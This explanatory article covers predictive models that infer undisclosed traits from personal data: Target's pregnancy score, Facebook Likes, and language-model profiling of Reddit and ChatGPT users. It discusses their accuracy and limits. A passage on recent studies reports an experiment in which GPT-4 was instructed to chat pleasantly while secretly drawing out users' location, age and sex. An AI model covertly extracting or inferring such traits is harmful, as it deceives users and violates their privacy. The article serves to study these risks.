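# Dual-use risks of predictive models trained on personal data: personalisation, manipulation and surveillance

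## How a record of behaviour becomes a statement about a person

A predictive model trained on personal data is a statistical program that estimates something unknown about a person from records of what that person and many others have bought, clicked, written or visited. Banks, insurers, tax offices, hospitals and advertisers all use such models. Some are used for behaviour prediction, estimating what a person will do, such as whether they will repay a loan. Others are used for attribute inference, estimating a trait that the person has not disclosed, such as an illness or a political leaning. In the best-known case of attribute inference, the American department store chain Target built a model to work out which of its customers were pregnant.

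### The Target pregnancy model

Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times Magazine article, traced the project to a question that two marketers asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who joined Target in 2002. They wanted to know whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". People buy most household goods out of habit, and coupons rarely change those habits, but they become easier to change around the birth of a child. Because American birth records are usually public, new parents then hear from every retailer at once. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors knew about the baby, and Pole thought the company had a good chance of keeping those women as customers for years.

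Target already assigned shoppers a code, the Guest ID, wherever it could, and linked it to their card purchases, coupons, survey answers and website visits. It also ran a baby-shower registry, on which women entered their due dates. Pole's team looked at how the registered women's shopping changed as those dates approached. The women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc some time in the first 20 weeks. A sudden run of scent-free soap, large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was near. The team used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a pregnancy score and an estimated due date for each shopper. Pole then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and gave the marketers a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

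There is good evidence that the project existed. Pole described it at an industry conference in October 2010, in a talk titled *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data to Improve Marketing ROI*. *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), a blog post about the recording by the consultancy Abbott Analytics, reports that the model added 30% more names to those of the women Target already knew to be pregnant, though some of the women added may not have been pregnant. Finer details, such as the 25 products and the due dates, come from Duhigg's interviews with Pole. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements were inaccurate and declined to say which. The shopper in Duhigg's article with an 87% chance of being pregnant is a fictional example that a Target employee made up.

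The best-known part of the story has much less evidence behind it. In Duhigg's account, a man complained angrily at a Target near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was still in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised instead, because she was pregnant. Duhigg's source is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and Duhigg gives no evidence that the mailing came from Pole's model. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at the conference. Siegel points out that Target disguised these mailings, for instance by printing a lawn mower next to the nappies, so a recipient's father should have noticed nothing. This casts doubt on the story but does not disprove it, because Duhigg does not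 say when Target began disguising the mailings.

Even if the anecdote is true, one correct prediction does not show how accurate the model was without a count of the wrong ones. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), a critical essay in the AI Incident Database, points out that a shop mailing maternity coupons at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, a few of whom would have fathers who did not know. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes Kaiser Fung, who built similar systems for retailers, on the "huge false positive issue" in such work. Fung also explains the lawn mowers differently, saying that Target mixed its offers because it knew many of the booklets would go to women who were not pregnant.

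### Data given, recorded and inferred

A woman who enters her due date on Target's baby registry provides that information herself. When she buys lotion, the till records the purchase against her Guest ID. A program calculates her pregnancy score, which she never stated and no device observed. In *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, the Article 29 Working Party (2017), then the European Union's advisory body on data protection, likewise distinguished between data that people provide, data that others observe about them, and data that someone derives or infers.

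The distinction between recorded and inferred statements is easy to lose in a database. A company's profile of a person is all the statements of both kinds that it holds about them, and these can look alike on the screen. Duhigg lists ethnicity, job history, reading habits and political leanings among the things Target could buy. A data broker, a company that collects and sells data about people it mostly has no dealings with, may have guessed a shopper's ethnicity from her surname and address. Target would still receive the guess as one more filled-in field.

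Some inferences are certain, such as an age worked out from a date of birth, but most are statistical. Custers and Vrabec (2024) give an example in *Tell me something new*. If 55% of all teenagers are gamers and John is a teenager, the probability that John is a gamer is 55%. The conclusion is about John, but the 55% still describes teenagers as a group, and the only thing known about John is his age.

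Inference also changes what a person reveals by shopping. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) writes that customers in the Target case thought they were revealing only that they bought things like soap and lotion.

### Training a model and applying it

Training a model and using it are separate steps, usually involving different people. In training, the analyst starts with people whose trait is already known. For Target these were the women on the registry, whom the analyst would compare with other shoppers. The analyst records the same facts about everyone, such as whether they bought unscented lotion, and uses a program to find the weights that best separate people with the trait from people without it. Analysts usually leave some people of known status out of this search and test the finished model on them, because a model can fit its training data well and do badly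 on anyone else.

Logistic regression, a standard method, shows what the weights do. The numbers here are invented. Let each product count as 1 if a woman has bought it recently and 0 if she has not:

z = −4.5 + 1.5 × lotion + 1.5 × supplements + 1 × cotton balls

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The second line converts the sum z into a probability of pregnancy between 0 and 1. The probability is about 1% for a woman who has bought none of the three products, just under 5% if she has bought only lotion, 18% if she has bought lotion and supplements, and 38% if she has bought all three. No single purchase is enough to conclude that she is pregnant, and even if she has bought all three, she probably isn't.

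In the application step, the analyst runs the same formula on people whose trait is unknown. This assumes that the new people behave like those in the training data, and running the formula doesn't test that assumption. The women on Target's registry had chosen to announce their pregnancies. A woman who is hiding hers may pay in cash or shop elsewhere, so a model trained on the registry would tend to miss her. The comparison group is also flawed, because some shoppers who never signed up are pregnant, and the training treats them as if they were not.

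### From a score to a decision

A score is a matter of degree, but a shop either sends a coupon booklet or doesn't, so somebody chooses a threshold and treats everyone above it as a positive case. The choice depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a booklet costs $1 to send and brings in $25 of profit when the recipient is pregnant. Sending it is then profitable for any woman whose chance of being pregnant is above 1 in 25, or 4%, including the woman who bought only lotion.

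Four measures describe how well such a rule works. Take an imaginary chain with 100,000 female customers, of whom the 4% threshold flags 12,000.

- **Base rate** is the share of a population that has the trait: if 2,000 of the 100,000 women are pregnant, the base rate is 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who have the trait: if 1,200 of the 12,000 flagged women are pregnant, precision is 10%.
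- **Recall** is the share of people with the trait whom the rule flags: 1,200 of the 2,000 pregnant women is a recall of 60%.
- **AUC** (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it: if each of the 2,000 pregnant women is paired with each of the 98,000 others, an AUC of 0.85 means that the pregnant woman has the higher score in 85% of those 196 million pairs.

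Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. The counts below are all consistent with one model whose AUC is about 0.85.

| Rule | Women flagged | Pregnant among them | Precision | Recall | All women classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag scores above 4% | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10% | 60% | 88.4% |
| Flag scores above 17% | 1,400 | 400 | 29% | 20% | 97.4% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% | 98.0% |

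The last column shows what people usually mean by accuracy, which is close to useless here because, when a trait is rare, a rule that flags no one gets the highest score.

The first row also shows how a model can be wrong about nine in ten of the people it flags and still be profitable. The 12,000 booklets cost $12,000 and bring in $30,000. Harford notes more generally that such analysis may be highly profitable without being anything like omniscient. But this calculation includes only the retailer's costs. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, a 2013 study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, gives the example of an unmarried woman whose family takes such a mailing as proof of a pregnancy, in a culture where that puts her in danger even if the model is wrong. A threshold suitable for sending coupons may therefore be far too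 low for a decision that can hurt someone.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and the link between them is a short formula (a form of Bayes' theorem). Call the share of people without the trait whom the rule flags anyway the false-alarm rate. In the first row it is 10,800 out of 98,000, or 11%. Then:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

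With a base rate of 2% this gives 0.012 ÷ 0.12, which is the 10% in the table. If the chain applies the same rule to subscribers of a parenting magazine, 20% of whom are pregnant, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision rises to 58% simply because a larger share of the group is pregnant. A precision figure from one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in another, and a model that does well on a sample with equal numbers of each group can do very badly on the general public.

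### Why an AUC of 0.85 does not mean 85% correct

Researchers often report AUC because it does not depend on the threshold or the base rate. That makes it useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. The wording of published results can also mislead. Kosinski and colleagues write in their abstract that their model tells Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", and explain only in the body of the paper that the figure is an AUC. Thirteen years later, Solove reports that researchers could correctly infer party affiliation 85% of the time.

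The two statements describe different tasks. For the AUC, the model receives one Democrat and one Republican and only has to put them in the right order. Guessing would succeed half the time, so the scale effectively starts at 0.5. In practice, a company or an agency has to choose a threshold and classify one person at a time, without knowing which group that person belongs to. Even if the population is split equally between the parties, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77% of people classified correctly at the best possible threshold (assuming that the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width). The gap is much wider for a rare trait. The pregnancy model in the table has the same AUC, but nine in ten of the women above its lower threshold are not pregnant.

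### Three uses of one score

Such models are dual-use because the holder of a score can use it for beneficial or harmful ends. Personalisation means adapting a service or message to what is known or inferred about its user, as when a shop shows a pregnant customer the vitamins she was about to look for. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, as when the shop times its offers for the weeks when she is too exhausted to compare prices. Surveillance is the systematic observation of people in order to identify, sort or control them, as when an employer scores its staff every month to see who may soon ask for leave.

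## Inferring traits that people have not disclosed

Target looked for a single trait and had a registry of women who had already announced it. Kosinski and colleagues instead tested how many different traits they could estimate from one everyday record of behaviour, Facebook Likes.

### From Facebook Likes to private traits

Facebook users endorse a page, such as one for a band, a brand or a joke, by giving it a Like. In 2013 Likes were public by default. Kosinski and colleagues used a Facebook app called myPersonality to obtain the Likes, profiles and psychological test scores of 58,466 American volunteers. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages, entering a 1 if the person had liked the page and a 0 if not. The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so about 99.7% of the entries were zeros.

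The researchers compressed the table before running a regression, which would have worked badly on the raw data. They had few known cases for some traits. Only 766 volunteers, for example, had said whether their parents stayed together until they were 21. When a table has far more columns than people, a regression can always find weights that fit the known cases perfectly but are useless for anyone else. To compress the table, the researchers used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique that replaces many overlapping columns with a few combined ones. If people who like one country singer tend to like several others, one number can replace most of those columns. Each person's 55,814 zeros and ones were reduced to 100 numbers, called components, or to 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, where known cases were scarcer.

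The last step was an ordinary regression on the components. For a numerical trait such as age it was linear:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are one person's components, and the program fits α and the β weights to data from people whose ages are known. The researchers used logistic regression for traits with two categories, as in the pregnancy example. They split the volunteers into ten groups, trained a model on nine and predicted the traits of the tenth. They repeated this for each group, so everyone's prediction came from a model trained without their data.

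The AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, 0.85 for political party, 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims and 0.75 for telling lesbians from straight women. It was between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and the use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. For parents' separation it was 0.60, not much better than guessing.

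For numerical traits, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience (one of the five traits in the most widely used model of personality), 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. These correlations make the predictions sound more accurate than they were. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, so guessing the average age for everybody would give a typical error of 10 years. A correlation of 0.75 reduces that error to about 6.6 years, while a correlation of 0.43 reduces the typical error for a trait by only about a tenth. Kosinski and colleagues point out that when the same people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores had a correlation of just 0.50. They are right that the Likes were therefore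 nearly as informative as the test, but the low correlation also shows that the test was noisy.

Very few predictions depended on Likes that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay". The model relied on popular pages that were each only slightly informative, including those of Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Avoiding openly gay content would therefore have done little to prevent the model from inferring a user's sexual orientation.

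Like the pregnancy model, this one would still have been wrong about most of the men it flagged, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the gay men also flags about 5% of the straight men, so about two in three of the men flagged would be straight.

### Why indirect evidence is enough

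Tastes and traits go together for ordinary social reasons. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several: people befriend others who resemble them, pick up habits from those friends, and live and work among people of similar background. Some links start by chance and then spread through a group. That may be the best explanation for the oddest result in the Likes study, that liking a page called "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. This link could arise even if the food had no special appeal to intelligent people, as long as some of the page's first fans happened to be intelligent and had friends like themselves.

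Any one such link is weak, but weak evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose that 4% of a population has some trait, which is odds of 1 to 24, and that each of several Likes is twice as common among people with the trait as among the rest (the numbers are invented). If the Likes are otherwise unrelated, each one doubles the odds:

odds after n Likes = (1 ÷ 24) × 2ⁿ

Three such Likes raise the probability to 25%, five to 57% and seven to 84%. Removing one of the seven lowers it only to 73%. This redundancy among Likes is the main reason people find it hard to control what others can infer about them.

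In practice the evidence adds up more slowly, because Likes overlap. A person who likes a singer's page and then her latest album's page has revealed only one taste. When Kosinski and colleagues gave their models between 1 and 300 Likes per person, even one Like gave better predictions than guessing, and each further Like helped less than the one before.

A person's traits can also be inferred from data about other people. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that inferred a total of 14 attributes from tweets, phone logs, browsing records and other traces. Three of those studies estimated people's sexual orientation from data about others in their social network, with an AUC of about 0.80. Two of the three used data from the defunct network Friendster and applied the approach to people who had never opened an account.

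### What language models changed

A model built on Likes must be trained separately for each trait, using thousands of people whose trait the analyst already knows. A large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text to read, write and reason about text, can infer traits without this extra training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Beyond Memorization*, using nine off-the-shelf models and the comments of 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of themed forums. They put each user's comments into a fixed prompt and asked for three guesses, in order of likelihood, for each of eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

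In the paper's main example, a Reddit user complains about a junction on their "commute": "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The researchers wrote this comment themselves, modelled on real ones, to protect the people in their data. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn that drivers make from the left-hand side of the road, and Melbourne is the city best known for it. The word "commute" suggests that the writer lives there and is not a tourist. GPT-4 had learned the link between hook turns and Melbourne from general text about traffic and cities, whereas a conventional classifier would have needed data on users with known locations, some of whom had written about hook turns.

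GPT-4 had not memorised anything about this commuter either. The essay *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that privacy research pays too much attention to memorisation. It treats attribute inference as a separate risk, because inference can affect people who do not appear in the training data. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning from 2016 to 2025, and found that attribute inference and two other neglected risks together received less than 8% of the attention.

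GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. First guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate for education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Staab and colleagues estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. The humans needed about 112 hours, so the model would have needed roughly half an hour.

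The cost figures are more informative than the accuracy figures. The researchers didn't know who the 520 users were, so they produced the "correct" answers by reading the same comments, with the help of the forum names and a search engine. They were confident enough to use only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each user), even though they had picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The 85.5% is therefore the share of the researchers' confident answers that GPT-4 also found, and it excludes the three-quarters of cases in which they could not tell. This limitation doesn't undermine the cost comparison, since GPT-4 and the researchers were reading the same comments. People could always have profiled strangers in this way, but few would have spent hours on each one.

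Staab and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could draw the information out. They instructed one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Other copies were instructed to play users who would not reveal these details. The chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time. No real people took part, so the test shows little more than that the approach is feasible.

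### What newer studies have measured

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Later researchers have automated more of the process and, in the better studies, compared the answers with what people said about themselves. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, a 2025 study, describes AutoProfiler, a system that collects whatever attributes it can find in a Reddit user's history. The researchers checked a random 1,000 of its inferences by hand and judged between 85% and 100% correct, depending on the system's stated confidence. Fewer than 5% of the users had given explicit identifiers. But the checkers, like the labellers in the 2023 study, could judge only whether an inference fitted the evidence.

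For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. They removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, then used Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. Llama's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese made country easier to infer. When Llama got the country or gender right, its answer usually stopped changing within the first 5% of the history.

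Political affiliation is harder to infer, because the writer may never mention politics. Lee and colleagues collected posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users active in a Republican or Democratic forum. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict each writer's party from posts on other subjects. Predictions from one Reddit user's comments in one forum had an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined each user's predictions, keeping only those with the highest confidence. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org. Posts about religion, economics, science and health were much more revealing than those about sport, music, fashion and films. The model's confidence was higher for texts containing words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which are not political in themselves but have acquired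 political associations.

These inferences again depend on accumulating weak evidence, which explains why results from a single post are so much worse. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, a study from October 2026, compares models' guesses about a single post's author with a baseline that ignores the post and always names the most common category. The models beat that baseline on only two of eight attributes, gender and ideology, and only slightly on ideology. GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini mostly refused to answer.

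| Trait and data | Study | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, from a ChatGPT history | Zaman and Garimella | F1 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender, from a ChatGPT history | Zaman and Garimella | F1 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket, from a ChatGPT history | Zaman and Garimella | F1 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Party, from non-political Reddit comments | Lee and colleagues | F1 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gender, from one post | *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* | 69% correct | 54% |
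| Ideology, from one post | *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* | 35% correct | 31% |

Language models have reduced the effort of inferring traits more than they have improved accuracy. On single texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.65, while the best conventional classifier, trained for the purpose, scored 0.61. Zaman and Garimella found almost no gain over a conventional model for age (0.51 against 0.48), but a large gain for country (0.86 against 0.52). GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, and *GraphProfiler*, a profiling study from September 2026, still used GPT-4o to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Published figures therefore probably understate what the best current models can infer, at least where the text contains relevant clues.

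Pictures and videos carry such signals too. *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, a 2026 paper, summarises earlier work in which models inferred people's location, demographic group and social class from ordinary photographs, and built more detailed profiles from several images of the same person. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked 60 human participants and several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to guess the posters' personal attributes. The models did better than the humans on every attribute, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because the videos came from only 58 people. The models' explanations were also unreliable. They often cited common objects such as mobile phones as evidence, when those objects made their guesses worse.

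### Traits that are hard to infer

Language models infer personality only modestly well from text, despite the trait's prominence in public debate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, a 2026 paper, cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality from Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at between 0.29 and 0.33. The paper also cites a study of other written text that found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Kosinski and colleagues did at least as well for openness and extraversion a decade earlier, using Facebook Likes.

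Income is also difficult to infer. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual income was 0.43, or 0.27 with Likes alone. A model that used only age, gender, ethnicity, postcode, education and industry did about as well as the Facebook data, at 0.42. Combining these details with the Facebook data and a personality test raised the correlation to 0.49, which still leaves about three-quarters of the variation in income unexplained. For a company that already holds a customer's basic details, the Facebook data would improve the prediction somewhat, but not by much.

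Political views are much harder to infer in more detail than which of two parties someone supports. Hinds and Joinson describe a study that placed people on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal and was right only 22% to 27% of the time. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of their Indian participants, and voting preference was the hardest of six traits to infer. Its best F1 score was 0.52, from ChatGPT logs, compared with 0.83 for religion, from YouTube searches.

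Some traits are hard to infer because they change faster than the record does. A relationship can end in a day, for example, while a list of Likes builds up over years. Other traits, such as happiness, are hard to measure, so even a perfect model would seem to make mistakes. Others leave few traces in behaviour, which is why it is surprising that parents' separation shows up in Likes at all.

Little evidence exists for several of the most sensitive traits. Hinds and Joinson found 241 studies on gender and 157 on age, many of them entries to one annual competition, but only nine on health and seven on sexual orientation. They also found the results hard to compare, because many authors reported simple accuracy but not precision and recall.

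### Doubts about labels, samples and time

To measure a model's accuracy, researchers need to know whether each person actually has the trait, and most have had to use a substitute for that knowledge. Kosinski and colleagues assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures, and took sexual orientation from the profile field in which users said whether they were interested in men or women. The men they counted as gay had therefore disclosed it on Facebook, just as Target's known cases were women who had announced their pregnancies. The AUC of 0.88 does not measure how well the model would identify men who kept their orientation secret, who have the most to lose from being identified.

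Other substitutes are also flawed. Matz and colleagues criticise an earlier study that assigned each Twitter user the average income for their stated occupation, which gave every accountant the same income. Researchers who study language models often avoid the problem by using synthetic users. *GraphProfiler* uses a benchmark of synthetic users alongside 208 real Reddit users, whose age and sex come from tags they attached to their own names. *Beyond PII*, a 2025 paper, notes that real-world data for this kind of research is scarce.

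The people studied are also easier to classify than most. Matz and colleagues dropped 1,580 of their 7,180 survey respondents for having too few Likes or too little text, so their result applies only to fairly active users. The problem is worst in politics, where researchers have tended to study people who announce their views. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) found that methods that had scored above 90% in earlier papers were right about 65% of the time on users who mentioned politics but did not declare a side. Since 60% of those users were Democrats, answering "Democrat" every time would have done nearly as well. A classifier trained on politicians was right about the same users only 11% of the time. Even these users were not typical, because only 262 of the original 10,000 accounts met the researchers' conditions, one of which was that a human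 reader could work out the person's politics.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has the same weakness, since everyone in it had either named a party or participated in a partisan forum. Their F1 of 0.80 is probably higher than they would get for Reddit users in general.

A language model needs no labelled sample, but it relies on correlations in its training text, which may not hold for the people it is describing. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that technical subjects indicate a man, that technical skill indicates a Westerner, that fluent English indicates an American and that current interests indicate a young person. The model mistook about half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people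 aged 45 or over. Some of these assumptions may be true on average somewhere, which is why they help with typical users, but they lead to errors about everyone else. For example, the model may confidently describe a female programmer in Lagos as an American man.

The correlations between people's language and their traits also change over time. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, followed 554 Twitter users from 2011 to 2015 and trained separate models on each year's tweets. Models that predicted gender lost roughly 7% to 12% of their accuracy when the researchers applied them to another year, even though the users were the same. Tweets about sleep and tiredness predicted an older user in 2011 but a younger one by 2015. Talk of meetings and professional skills went from predicting a younger user to predicting an older one, partly because Twitter's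 early users had grown up and found jobs.

New correlations replace the old ones. Discussion of entertainment was more useful to GPT-4o for inferring a person's party in Reddit comments that Lee and colleagues gathered in 2024 than in Debate.org debates from 2007 to 2018. They suggest that this is partly because lifestyle and entertainment have become more political. If so, a model may be able to infer more from an old post about a pop star now than it could have when the post was written.

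## Predicting what people will do

Companies often care more about what a person will do next, which is not yet a fact when a model predicts it, than about existing traits such as age or religion. Target, for example, could want to know three things about a shopper. Attribute inference estimates whether she is pregnant now. Behaviour prediction estimates whether she will buy nappies at Target in the spring. Response prediction estimates how a person's behaviour would change if the company showed or offered them something, such as whether a coupon would bring her to Target for nappies she would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

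### Why response prediction needs experiments

A coupon is wasted on a woman who would have bought the nappies at full price, and a shop that credits the coupon with her purchase overstates what it achieved. The shop needs to know the difference that the coupon makes:

response = E[Y | shown, x] − E[Y | not shown, x]

Here x is what the company knows about a person, Y is the outcome (1 if she buys, 0 if she doesn't) and E[...] is the average outcome among people with the same x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coupon raises a regular customer's chance of buying from 90% to 91% and an occasional customer's from 10% to 25%. Behaviour prediction ranks the regular customer first because she is more likely to buy, while response prediction ranks the occasional customer first because the coupon raises her chance by 15 percentage points rather than 1.

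Nobody can directly observe how an action changes one person's behaviour. *Robust Uplift Modeling with Large-Scale Contexts for Real-time Marketing* (2025) explains that a company that has given a customer a discount cannot also see what that customer would have done without it. Analysts have to compare different people instead, and ordinary records often make that comparison misleading.

A shop might have 10,000 customers who look identical in its data, although 2,000 are keen and have a 50% chance of buying, while the other 8,000 have a 5% chance. Seeing an online advert raises any customer's chance by 2 percentage points. Keen customers spend more time online, so 1,500 of them see the advert, along with 1,500 of the others. Of the people who see it, 29.5% buy, compared with 8.2% of those who don't. Comparing these rates makes the advert's effect look like 21 points, about ten times the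 true effect.

If the shop instead chooses at random who sees the advert, keen customers are spread evenly across both groups and the gap shrinks to about 2 points. The formula gives the true effect only if, among people with the same x, whether someone saw the advert was unrelated to how likely they were to buy. Random assignment guarantees this, but an analyst who has only records must assume it, as *TSCAN* (2025) does in estimating how marketing campaigns affect merchants' orders on a food-ordering platform. The assumption often fails in advertising. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) cites several large field experiments in which estimates from records differed substantially from the randomised results. A political campaign that wants to know whom its message persuades faces the same problem.

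### A contest to predict births

Analysts can test predictions of behaviour without an experiment, by waiting to see what people do. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested how well such predictions work under unusually good conditions. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. All the teams could use a long-running national survey covering health, values, relationships and plans for children. A smaller group also worked with government registers on all 5.9 million residents in the age range. The registers recorded income, jobs, education, housing and family ties, mostly going back to the mid-1990s, but not medical treatments.

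The contest ranked models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by sacrificing one for the other. In the registers, 15% of people had a child. A rule that flagged everyone would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%. The ordinary average of the two is 0.575, but F1 is only 0.26.

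| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Nearly half of the people flagged by the best register model did not have a child, and the model missed more than a third of those who did. The survey model did better with a tiny fraction of the data. Part of its lead comes from the survey's higher base rate, which raises F1. When the organisers matched that base rate to the registers', the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, only slightly above the register model's 0.59. But the survey model still made smaller errors when they compared the two models on the same people.

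The survey's main advantage was its question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answer to this question scored 0.64, and 38% of the survey models scored higher.

The best models also scored three times as high as a simple regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This comparison overstates their advantage, because the regression flagged only people it gave more than a 50% chance of having a child, whereas several teams tuned their thresholds to maximise F1. The regression scored 0.19 on the registers, which is worse than flagging everyone.

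More elaborate methods did not help. The winners in both parts of the contest used ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no rules. On the registers, one team trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, on sequences of life events, and another fine-tuned an LLM on life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57. More data would probably not have helped much either, since adding people beyond about 100,000 improved the results only marginally. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

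Some of the error is due to chance, because a couple who want a child may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population with the same ages, partnership statuses and intentions as real survey respondents. They assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years would try continuously. They gave each of these people a random level of fertility based on medical research, then used chance to determine when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth. Everyone else could have a child only through contraceptive failure, which the researchers assumed caused between 1% and 17% of births.

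They then trained a model on the simulated people's ages, partnerships and intentions. Only chance could make this model wrong, so its F1 is an estimate of the highest score any model could reach. The F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for one like the registers'.

The real models fell well short of this ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their error. The rest may come from missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance, but the contest results don't show how much each contributes. The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, because real couples separate and change their minds. But it could be higher if some of the variation that the simulation treats as random has genetic or environmental causes that researchers could measure.

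### Hundreds of outcomes at once

Births might be unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) applied one procedure to 484 outcomes to see whether any were easier to predict. Their data came from a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They used more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age nine to predict outcomes at age 15, such as whether the teenager had ever been suspended from school, how often they ate breakfast and how much the household earned. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best using data from some of the families and tested it on others.

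The researchers measured success by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. The median across outcomes was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

Cantrell and colleagues also found that the complex models predicted only slightly better than a regression on the single most informative feature. The median gain in R² was 0.01 overall and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier studies with similar results, in which a single variable, or information about a neighbourhood or school district, predicted nearly as well as far more complex models.

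The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model using only sex and height at age nine predicted as well as the best of the thousands of models. Scales that combine several survey answers were easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because some of the noise in individual answers cancels out.

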